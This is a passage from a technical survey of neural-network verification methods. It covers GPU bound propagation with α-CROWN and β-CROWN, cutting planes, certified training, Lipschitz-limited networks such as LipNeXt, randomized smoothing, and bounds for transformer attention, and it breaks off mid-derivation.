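Few queries were easy for every verifier. A single weak verifier can bring the last column down to zero, so that column alone does not show that the verifiers complement one another. König therefore also calculated each verifier's marginal contribution and Shapley value. The marginal contribution is the number of queries the whole group would lose without that verifier. The Shapley value is the average number of queries the verifier adds, taken over every order in which the group could be assembled.

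Suppose verifier A solves 90 queries and verifier B solves 60, including 20 that A cannot solve. Together they solve 110, which a ranking by individual totals would not show. B ranks well behind A, but its marginal contribution is 20 queries. Its Shapley value is 40, the average of the 60 queries it adds when counted first and the 20 it adds when counted second. A's Shapley value is 70, the average of 90 and 50.

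König found that the leading verifiers complemented one another by solving partly different sets of queries. This also happened in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN had similar results on fully connected networks but each solved many queries that the other could not.

The clearest example comes from networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. On 600 MNIST queries, the CPU-based verifier VeriNet solved 556, while two GPU verifiers together solved 319. On 600 CIFAR-10 queries, VeriNet solved none and the GPU verifiers solved 497. Someone using only VeriNet would conclude that moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 makes these networks impossible to verify, while someone using the GPU verifiers would conclude that it makes them easier to verify. The second conclusion would be just as unreliable, because 494 of the 497 CIFAR-10 results were violations.

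## Do GPUs and better search change how the cost grows?

α,β-CROWN, which has won every recent competition, bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. This approach has cut the time per subproblem by a factor of hundreds or thousands since 2020, and better search has cut the number of subproblems. Both let verifiers settle harder queries within the same time limit. They need not change how fast the cost grows, because a cost that doubles with every extra level of splitting also doubles on a faster machine.

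### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

A GPU has thousands of small processing units that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at the same time. Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, which divides easily among these units. The subproblems of one query also use the same weights, so a verifier can stack their coefficients and multiply them all by a weight matrix in one operation. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems together.

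Linear-program solvers are much harder to run on GPUs. The simplex method, for instance, moves from one corner of the allowed region to a better one, and each step depends on the last. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al.) compared the commercial solver Gurobi with its own GPU routine for tightening neuron limits. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even when capped at ten steps, while the GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds and was nearly as accurate.

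GPUs can now compute a single bound very quickly, even on a large network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, which proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. GPUPoly is incomplete, but if a complete verifier computed bounds one after another at this speed, it could compute about 104,000 in an hour, enough for a full tree with only 15 levels of splits on a network this large.

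### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Fast bounds were too loose for complete verification until researchers found a quick way to tighten them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this by tuning α, the slope of the line below each unstable neuron's ReLU. The method, now known as α-CROWN, works as follows:

1. Give every unstable neuron a slope between 0 and 1, and compute the bound with a backward pass.
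2. Compute how the bound would change with each slope, using the same software that computes gradients for training networks.
3. Move each slope slightly in the direction that raises the bound, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the bound is positive, stops improving or reaches a step limit.

Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point. Xu and colleagues used up to 100 steps for the original query and 10 for each batch of subproblems.

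A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows the effect. Its margin is

0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where the two ReLUs are separate neurons that happen to be identical. The true margin is always 0.1. CROWN replaces the first neuron by αx and the second by its upper line, (x + 1)/2, which gives −0.4 + (α − ½)x. The lowest value of this expression is −0.4 − |α − ½|. A slope of 0 or 1 therefore gives a bound of −0.9, and the best slope, ½, gives −0.4. Tuning halves the relaxation gap, but the verifier still has to split.

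If the neurons' limits stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because the slopes in early layers also affect the limits in later ones, so tuning them can shrink the triangles, which are fixed in the linear program.

Xu and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributed, using one processor core and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The baseline was BaBSR with linear programs, and every version used BaBSR's rule for choosing splits. The Base and Deep networks both classify CIFAR-10 images and have 3,172 and 3,756 ReLUs, respectively. "Easy" queries had taken BaBSR less than 800 seconds, and "medium" queries had taken it 800 to 2,400 seconds.

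| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 s | 1,335 s | 2,855 s |
| GPU batches, slopes not tuned | 587 s | 1,470 s | 2,999 s |
| Slopes tuned, one split at a time | 94 s | 362 s | 287 s |
| Slopes tuned, GPU batches | 12 s | 42 s | 82 s |

GPU batches alone did not help, probably because the untuned bounds settled so few subproblems that the verifier kept falling back on linear programs. With tuned bounds, batches made the verifier another 3.5 to 9 times faster. The full method was also much faster than BaBSR on a single processor core with no GPU, so part of the gain came from the algorithm.

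### β-CROWN: using the split constraints

α-CROWN uses only part of the information in a split. If the verifier assumes that a neuron is off, it replaces the neuron by 0, but it does not exclude the inputs for which the neuron would be on.

Suppose the verifier has split both neurons in the example and is checking the case where the first is off and the second is on. This case requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so x must be 0. α-CROWN does not use these constraints and minimises 0.1 − x over the whole range, which gives −0.9. The bound is still negative, and no neurons are left to split. Xu and colleagues used a network of this kind to prove that their bounds alone do not make a verifier complete, so their verifier called a linear-program solver in such cases.

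β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, includes the constraints in the bound. Each split neuron gets a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. If the neuron's sum is z, the verifier adds βz to the margin when it assumes z ≤ 0, and subtracts βz when it assumes z ≥ 0. For every input that fits the assumption, this change is zero or negative, so the result is a valid lower bound whatever the value of β. In the example, the constraint x ≤ 0 changes the expression to

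0.1 − x + βx,

whose lowest value is 0.1 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.9. With β = 1 it is 0.1, which proves the case.

In a deeper network, the verifier adds these terms layer by layer during the backward pass and tunes all the α and β values together. Each pass takes about as long as in CROWN. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed neuron limits, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit, so the verifier can discard the subproblem.

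β-CROWN was tested on 100 queries per network with a one-hour limit. The table compares its results with BaBSR's published results. Both verifiers use the same rule for choosing splits.

| Network | Method | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Deep | Linear programs | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
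| Deep | β-CROWN | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |

On Base, the average time per subproblem fell from 2.3 seconds with linear programs to 0.44 milliseconds with β-CROWN, a factor of about 5,000. Total time fell only about tenfold because β-CROWN processed 500 times as many subproblems. The comparison is rough because timeouts cut short both the running times and the subproblem counts for linear programs.

### What a faster machine buys

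If each extra level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, a machine 1,000 times faster can search only about ten more levels in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. A query that requires 60 more levels than the old machine could search still requires about 50 more than the faster one can.

The benefit of ten more levels depends on how much each split improves the bound. In the earlier model of searches near the decision boundary, each level multiplies the relaxation gap by r. Ten more levels let the verifier prove margins about 1,000 times smaller if r is 0.5, 9 times smaller if r is 0.8, and only 3 times smaller if r is 0.9.

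A faster machine helps more where the cost grows as a power of the network's size. If the time to compute one bound grows with the cube of the width, a thousandfold speed-up allows layers ten times as wide. If the number of regions grows with the fifth power of the number of neurons, as it can with five inputs, the same speed-up allows about four times as many neurons.

In one of the largest published searches, Zhou and colleagues verified a controller for a simulated quadrotor using 1.11 billion subproblems. The search took 78,818 seconds, or almost 22 hours, at about 14,000 subproblems per second. A full tree with only 29 levels of splits contains nearly as many subproblems as the whole search.

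### Loose bounds in large numbers

This arithmetic assumes that the algorithm stays the same, but GPUs also changed which algorithm works best. When each bound required a linear program, it made sense to spend time on tight bounds and keep the search small. Once GPUs could compute a looser bound in a tiny fraction of that time, a larger search could finish sooner.

Xu and colleagues' results on Base show this trade-off clearly, because neither verifier timed out on the easy or medium queries. On the easy queries, the GPU verifier needed 4.4 times as many subproblems as BaBSR (2,589 versus 585) but spent about 1/195 as long on each, so it was 44 times faster overall. On the medium queries, it needed 6.3 times as many (9,233 versus 1,471) and was 32 times faster.

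On this network, the GPU's advantage shrank as the queries got harder. Running times were lower with the GPU but rose more steeply. The choice of queries probably doesn't explain this, because they were grouped by BaBSR's own times, which should exaggerate BaBSR's growth relative to other verifiers. But two averages are weak evidence of a trend, and a few hard queries may dominate them.

On the Deep network, by contrast, β-CROWN needed only about half as many subproblems as linear programs did, and the true difference is probably larger because 39% of the linear-program runs timed out. The faster bounds were apparently also tighter, perhaps because tuning had improved the neurons' limits. In such cases, the cost can fall by more than the hardware's speed alone would explain.

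Fast methods can also produce tighter bounds than much more sophisticated ones. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO, a GPU method based on semidefinite programs, on 100 images for each of two networks. β-CROWN computed tighter bounds in three minutes per image than SDP-FO did in an average of 178 minutes. But speed cannot make up for a very loose first bound, which is why branch and bound helped α-CROWN so little in the SDP-CROWN experiment.

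### Memory limits the batch

A GPU has to store data for every subproblem in a batch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the memory this takes on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons. A batch of 512 subproblems needed 212 megabytes and a batch of 4,096 needed 1,537, although the weights take up only 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all the memory held α values. At this rate, a GPU with 24 gigabytes could hold about 65,000 subproblems of this very small network.

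The number of α values can grow faster than the network, because each hidden neuron's limits may need their own set of slopes. Wang and colleagues put the total on the order of L²w² for L layers of w neurons, and reduce it to the order of L²w by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, sharing reduces the count from roughly 100 million to 100,000. Even with sharing, fewer subproblems fit in each batch as networks grow, so the GPU loses some of its advantage.

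Vorobyov and Ilyushin also split the data across two Nvidia A40 GPUs, using two techniques from the training of large models. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds. It cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. But to limit communication between the GPUs, it used interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. The change in the bounds was negligible on a competition network labelled 256×2, but reached 5.6 on the 256×4 version and 792 on the 256×6 version.

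Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each matrix when a layer needs it. It cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound it saved almost no memory, because the α values filled it.

Both techniques save memory, not time. Dividing the subproblems among GPUs could save time, but each extra level of splitting still doubles the number of subproblems. Even with no communication overhead, two GPUs allow only one more level in the same time, and 1,024 allow ten more.

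### Reducing the number of subproblems

Choosing better splits is the simplest way to shrink a search. BaBSR ranks neurons by a quick estimate. Filtered smart branching instead computes actual bounds for the few most promising neurons and picks the best. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Base, filtered smart branching cut β-CROWN's average number of subproblems from 509,609 to 208,018 and its time from 226 to 118 seconds. A neural network can also learn to choose splits. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, one such network reduced the number of linear-program subproblems on easy Base queries from 585 to 301.

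Cutting planes tighten the bounds by adding linear inequalities that rule out some combinations of values the relaxation allows, but none that a violating input could produce. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds these inequalities to bound propagation on a GPU. It gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which may not find any in time on a large network.

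Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the solver by using what the search has already proved. Suppose their method, BICCOS, has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on. If z is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this means

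z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

The relaxation allows z to take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 for both neurons, which the new inequality excludes. But the inequality doesn't help in the remaining branches of the same tree, because each already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof works with fewer assumptions. If the property holds whenever neuron 3 is off, the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on everywhere else. BICCOS also starts by growing several small trees, since an inequality from one tree can help in another.

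On two sets of large image classifiers, BICCOS proved 125 CIFAR-100 and 140 TinyImageNet properties, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. Cuts from the solver gave no improvement. *Clip-and-Verify* later reported only 121 and 138 for BICCOS, so much of its gain on these sets may depend on the machine or settings. The gain was larger on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where BICCOS raised the share of images proved from 47.5% to 54.5%, out of at most 65% that could be proved.

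*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) takes a similar idea from Boolean solvers. Its verifier, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning, which records combinations of neuron states that the search has ruled out. It also restarts the search from time to time. If it has recorded that neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be off, and a later branch turns neuron 1 off, it can turn neuron 3 on without a split. An inequality can help before the search has fixed either neuron, but a logical rule is much quicker to apply.

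*Clip-and-Verify* uses split constraints to shrink the input box. In the example with two identical neurons, assuming the first is on means x ≥ 0, so the verifier can cut the range of x from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The second neuron is on throughout this smaller range, so it doesn't need a split of its own. β-CROWN could also tighten the second neuron's limits, but doing this for every hidden neuron takes so long that implementations usually keep the original limits.

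With many inputs, the verifier computes how far each input can move while the others take the values that best help satisfy the constraint. It then uses stored linear bounds to update the neurons' limits. In one example by Zhou and colleagues, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. Their more thorough variant also applies the constraints directly to selected neurons, using multipliers like β.

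### Has the growth rate changed?

The published results show faster verification, but they do not establish that verification time grows more slowly. A method that always halves the number of subproblems saves one level of splitting, however deep the search. A method that slowed the growth would save more levels in deeper searches.

The thorough variant of *Clip-and-Verify* hints at this. The table gives the variant's subproblem counts per property proved, and each reduction as a number of halvings.

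| Query set | Subproblems per property, before | After | Halvings | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | 22,900 | 11,000 | 1.1 | 1,581 s, then 2,846 s |
| ACAS Xu | 51,800 | 11,000 | 2.2 | 281 s, then 169 s |
| lsnc | 3.6 million | 133,000 | 4.7 | 115 s, then 84 s |

The largest searches shrank the most, but their size may not be the reason, because the three sets contain different kinds of networks. The reductions in running time also don't follow the same pattern. A proper test would run both versions on queries that differ only in network size or perturbation radius, and count the subproblems.

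Savings could in principle grow faster. In Boolean logic, clause learning makes some proofs exponentially shorter than any plain tree search can. The worst-case theorems apply to every exact algorithm on any hardware, but they do not rule out similar gains on ordinary networks.

The identical neurons show how clipping could change the growth rate. Suppose the margin is 0.1 plus the differences within k such pairs, each with its own input. Without clipping, the verifier has to split both neurons in every pair, which gives 4^k final subproblems. Clipping reduces this to one split per pair and 2^k final subproblems, so ten pairs give 1,024 instead of about a million. The saving is this large only because x = 0 satisfies both constraints in the contradictory cases, which keeps them in the search. If no input satisfied both, β-CROWN could discard those cases immediately, and clipping would reduce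 the number of final subproblems only by a factor of about three.

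## Which guarantees stay cheap as networks grow, and what do they give up?

If checking a guarantee takes a fixed number of passes through the network, the computation needed grows only as fast as the computation needed to run the network. Branch and bound has no fixed limit on the number of passes. To avoid this search, researchers train networks whose first bounds are already tight, build networks whose outputs cannot change much when the input changes slightly, or accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

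### Training for tight bounds

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the correct class's lead over rival i. Certified training replaces each lead with a guaranteed lower bound over the whole perturbation box, usually from interval arithmetic. With a single rival, a lead of 2 on the original image gives a loss of 0.13. If interval arithmetic can guarantee only that the lead stays above −1, the certified loss is 1.31. Training can lower this loss by making the network more robust or by making its interval bounds tighter, and it does both.

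Adversarial training applies the same formula to the worst input an attack finds, which underestimates the true worst-case loss, while the interval version overestimates it. Most current methods mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, set α to 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255, so a very small weight on the interval loss is enough at the smaller radius. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around the input that the attack found. Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not undermine the guarantee, because a verifier checks the finished network.

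Training with interval bounds, the loosest kind, usually gives better results than training with linear bounds, even though linear bounds are much tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

Certified training makes robustness easier to prove. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, De Palma's verifier proved robustness for 64.4% when the network had certified training and 1.2% when the same architecture had adversarial training. Certified training also lowers accuracy, as the next table shows. The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues and the last from De Palma. Both methods use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for the certified one. "Under attack" means accuracy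 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Images and radius | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Clean accuracy, certified | Under attack, adversarial | Under attack, certified | Proved, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
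| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 17.9% | 14.0% |

At 8/255 the certified network loses 20 points of clean accuracy but only about 5 points under attack, so someone who expects attacks gives up much less accuracy than someone who doesn't. The last two columns are also close together. An image that an attack can change is not robust, so even a perfect verifier would raise the proved share at 8/255 by less than one point. Most of the shortfall comes from the network's own lack of robustness.

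Progress at radius 8/255 has nearly stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the older methods' training settings, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. Plain interval training then reached 35.4% at that radius, within half a point of the figure in the table. At 2/255, the newer losses beat plain interval training by about nine points. On TinyImageNet, the same tuning raised MTL-IBP to 30.7% proved, above the table's figure, at almost the same clean accuracy.

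All these percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos followed the field's common practice of choosing training settings using the test images, to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings using separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

Certified training also doesn't always remove the need for search. For an earlier MTL-IBP network at 2/255, bounds without splitting verified 51.4% of the images, and complete verification raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%, so the guarantee needs almost no search at the radius where accuracy is lower. De Palma estimates that verifying one network on the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 30 hours at 2/255, almost seven times as long as training it, and about 3 hours at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to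 verify instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

Checking a network with interval bounds takes about two forward passes at any size, so computation doesn't prevent anyone from training a much larger network this way. But the standard test network still has only seven layers, and it misclassifies more than 70% of clean images on a small-image version of ImageNet. The approach also requires control over training. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, notes that these methods need an extra term in the training loss and until recently worked with few kinds of architecture.

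### Networks that cannot change quickly

A different approach limits how fast the output can change anywhere, so that no analysis of individual neurons is necessary. Consider a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a single number f(x). The function f has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between them. Suppose that f(x) is positive. Then

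f(x′) ≥ f(x) − K‖x − x′‖,

which stays positive as long as ‖x − x′‖ is below f(x)/K. The same argument works for negative values, so the prediction cannot change within a radius of

|f(x)| / K.

If the score f(x) is 0.6 and the Lipschitz constant K is 2, the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. K depends only on the weights, so we compute it once, and certifying each image then takes a single forward pass. With more than two classes, we apply the same argument to the difference between the correct class's score and each other score. If K bounds how fast the whole vector of scores can change, the difference between two scores can change at most √2·K times as fast as the input. The certified radius is then the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) divided by √2·K.

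Finding a useful K is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it may be far too large because successive layers may stretch different directions most. For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 3,325, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every input. Each has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of their constants is also 1 at any depth.

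*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this idea to build image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. Previous Lipschitz-limited networks mostly had fewer than 100 million.

The first obstacle was keeping the weights orthogonal during training, because an ordinary training step destroys the property. Many earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers at every step, which takes expensive operations such as matrix inversion. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so the product remains orthogonal. Large models train with small steps, so a few terms of the series

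exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

are enough. The terms left out cause small errors that add up, and once per pass through the training data LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Small errors do matter here. A 32-block LipNeXt applies about 96 such matrices in a row, and if each stretched lengths by just 0.1%, K could reach 1.1 and every certified radius would be 10% too large.

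The second obstacle was combining information from neighbouring pixels, which most image classifiers do with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each of four directions and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also replaces the ReLU with an absolute value on three quarters of its channels, which never increases a distance.

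The next table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly with a guarantee at that radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-limited designs.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
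|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with computer-generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

This is the clearest example of a deterministic guarantee that does not require sharply more computation as networks grow. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the verification competition, and still needs only one pass per image.

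The gain in certified accuracy is smaller. At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter model beats the best BRONet by half a percentage point with 23 times as many parameters, although LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet and might improve if it did. Hu and colleagues argue that performance keeps rising with size. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, they widened the layers to grow the model from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, and each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points. This steady gain held only for width. Going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 layers added nothing.

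Training is also practical. On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, a pass through the data took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

The guarantee covers only small Euclidean changes to the inputs of image classifiers built to be certified. For an image with 224 by 224 pixels and colour values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values moves each by 0.0026, about two thirds of one step on the usual 256-level scale. At a radius of 36/255, each value moves by less than a tenth of a step. The certificate allows larger changes to individual values only if fewer values change.

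The method also cannot certify an existing model after the fact. For ordinary weights, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues write that attention, the central operation of transformers, "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Limiting sensitivity also helps little with properties that must hold over a wide range of inputs, such as those of the ACAS Xu networks.

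Lipschitz limits can also work for per-coordinate changes. SortNet is an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for such changes. Melis and colleagues report that it is provably robust on 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, about 4.5 percentage points more than the best ReLU network in their comparison. At 2/255, it is about eight points worse than the best ReLU network.

### Voting over noisy copies

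Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. It takes any classifier, adds random noise to the image many times, and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. After a change of Euclidean length r, this probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

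where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give this bound in an equivalent form. It describes the worst possible classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane, with the image moving straight towards it. The winning class keeps its majority as long as the bound is above one half, which means

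r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates it from n noisy copies. Suppose all n receive the same class. If p were below q, the chance of this would be less than qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = 0.001 gives a lower limit of 0.001^(1/n) for p, with an error rate of at most 0.001. This is the highest limit that n copies can give at that error rate, so n also caps the radius.

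| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

This calculation does not use the network's width, depth or parameter count. A pass through a larger network takes longer, but the number of passes stays the same. Enlarging the radius takes many more passes, since a hundred times as many copies extend it only from 2.5σ to 3.8σ. Raising σ extends it with less computation, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images and makes more mistakes.

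The results are good at small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified correct predictions for 56.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, using σ = 0.5 and 2,000 passes per image. That is 15 percentage points more than LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter model achieved at nearly the same radius, although the networks and test procedures differ.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image that is not robust, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical, and that the computation it requires has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 test images. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the error rate can be made very small, though never zero. If all copies agree, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius, because 0.000001^(1/(2n)) equals 0.001^(1/n), where n is the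 original number of copies. The objection about computation is harder to answer, since thousands of passes per prediction is a lot for a large model.

Smoothing can be applied to an existing model, even one available only through an online interface. However, the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original model's prediction for a single image. A model that was not trained on noisy images may also classify them poorly, so some researchers first remove the noise with a separate network.

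Per-coordinate changes cause a more basic difficulty. If each of d coordinates may move by ε, smoothing has to certify a radius of ε√d, the distance to the corners of the box of allowed changes. At ε = 8/255, this radius is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an image with 150,528 values. Certifying a radius of 12.2 requires σ to be at least 3.2, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. Noise that strong obscures an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

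No guarantee based only on p and Gaussian noise can be tighter than this bound. The flat boundary in the worst case may face a corner of the box, so moving every coordinate by ε can bring the image ε√d closer to the boundary. A tighter guarantee would need more information about the classifier, which would give up some of the independence from the network that keeps smoothing's computation low.

### Counting violations instead of excluding them

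*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), an older proposal, weakens the property itself by limiting the share of allowed inputs that may violate it, instead of requiring that none do. Its tool, PROVERO, runs the network on randomly drawn inputs. The user chooses a threshold for the share of violations, a tolerance and an error rate. PROVERO returns "yes" if the share is below the threshold and "no" if it exceeds the threshold by more than the tolerance, and each answer is correct with the probability set by the error rate.

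As with smoothing, the number of samples does not depend on the size of the network, but it can still be large. Estimating the share directly with a tolerance of 0.001 and an error rate of 1% takes about 55 million samples, or more than 1,000 GPU hours on a 152-layer image classifier. PROVERO needs far fewer samples because it tests whether the share is above the threshold without first estimating it precisely. Baluta and colleagues report certifying large image classifiers within an hour.

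The weakness is that the share of inputs that violate the property can be tiny without being zero. PROVERO would pass the earlier query with a linear margin at any practical threshold, although an attack finds a violation there in a single step. Baluta and colleagues argue that a small, known failure rate is enough for many uses, and they mention proposed safety standards for self-driving cars. They also found that the largest radius at which violations stay rare correlates strongly with the distances at which well-known attacks succeed. This radius is therefore useful for comparing two networks, but it does not rule out an attack on either.

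Newer methods extend the statistical guarantee from one input to a whole population. Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, replaces smoothing's certificate with a quick test on one noisy copy of the input, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. It uses a sample of ordinary images to set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed their prediction.

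On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56.1% of the images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing (both figures include images the classifier got wrong). The quick test needed one pass per image instead of 1,950, or 51 instead of 2,000 counting the passes that choose the class. Running full smoothing on the images that failed the quick test raised the approved share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 passes per image.

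The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if 561 of 1,000 images pass, up to 50 of those approvals (9%) could be wrong, and all 50 could belong to one class. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that most inputs in practice are not attacks, so a small average error is acceptable if it makes the check fast enough for large models. Their guarantee holds for any small change an attacker makes to an image, but it assumes that the original images resemble the sample used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose which images to submit can violate that assumption.

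## How large are the transformers that have been verified?

Verifiers have handled only small transformers, the networks behind today's language models. One of the largest in a published experiment is a sentence classifier from 2026 with about 9.4 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers, and its proofs allow only one word to change. The largest version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters, but it avoids much of the difficulty by leaving out attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from other networks.

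### What attention adds

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer then uses fixed weights to compute three new lists for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between tokens i and j is

s(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √m,

where m is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The output for token i is the average of all the values, using these weights. Layers of ordinary neurons follow each attention layer, and a step called layer normalization rescales each token's numbers.

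Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so its sums are linear. Attention multiplies queries by keys and then softmax weights by values, and both factors in these products can vary. A six-layer transformer that reads 32 tokens, with 512 numbers and 512 ReLUs per token in each layer, computes about 6.3 million such products but only about 98,000 ReLUs. Changing one word affects only some of the products in the first layer, but after that layer every token's numbers depend on the changed word.

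### Bounding one score

Suppose that one entry of a query, q, lies between a and b, and the matching entry of a key, k, lies between c and d. Interval arithmetic multiplies the ends of the two ranges and keeps the lowest and highest results, which loses any connection between q and k. A linear bound can keep that connection. Neither q − a nor d − k is ever negative, so

(q − a)(d − k) ≥ 0, which gives qk ≤ dq + ak − ad.

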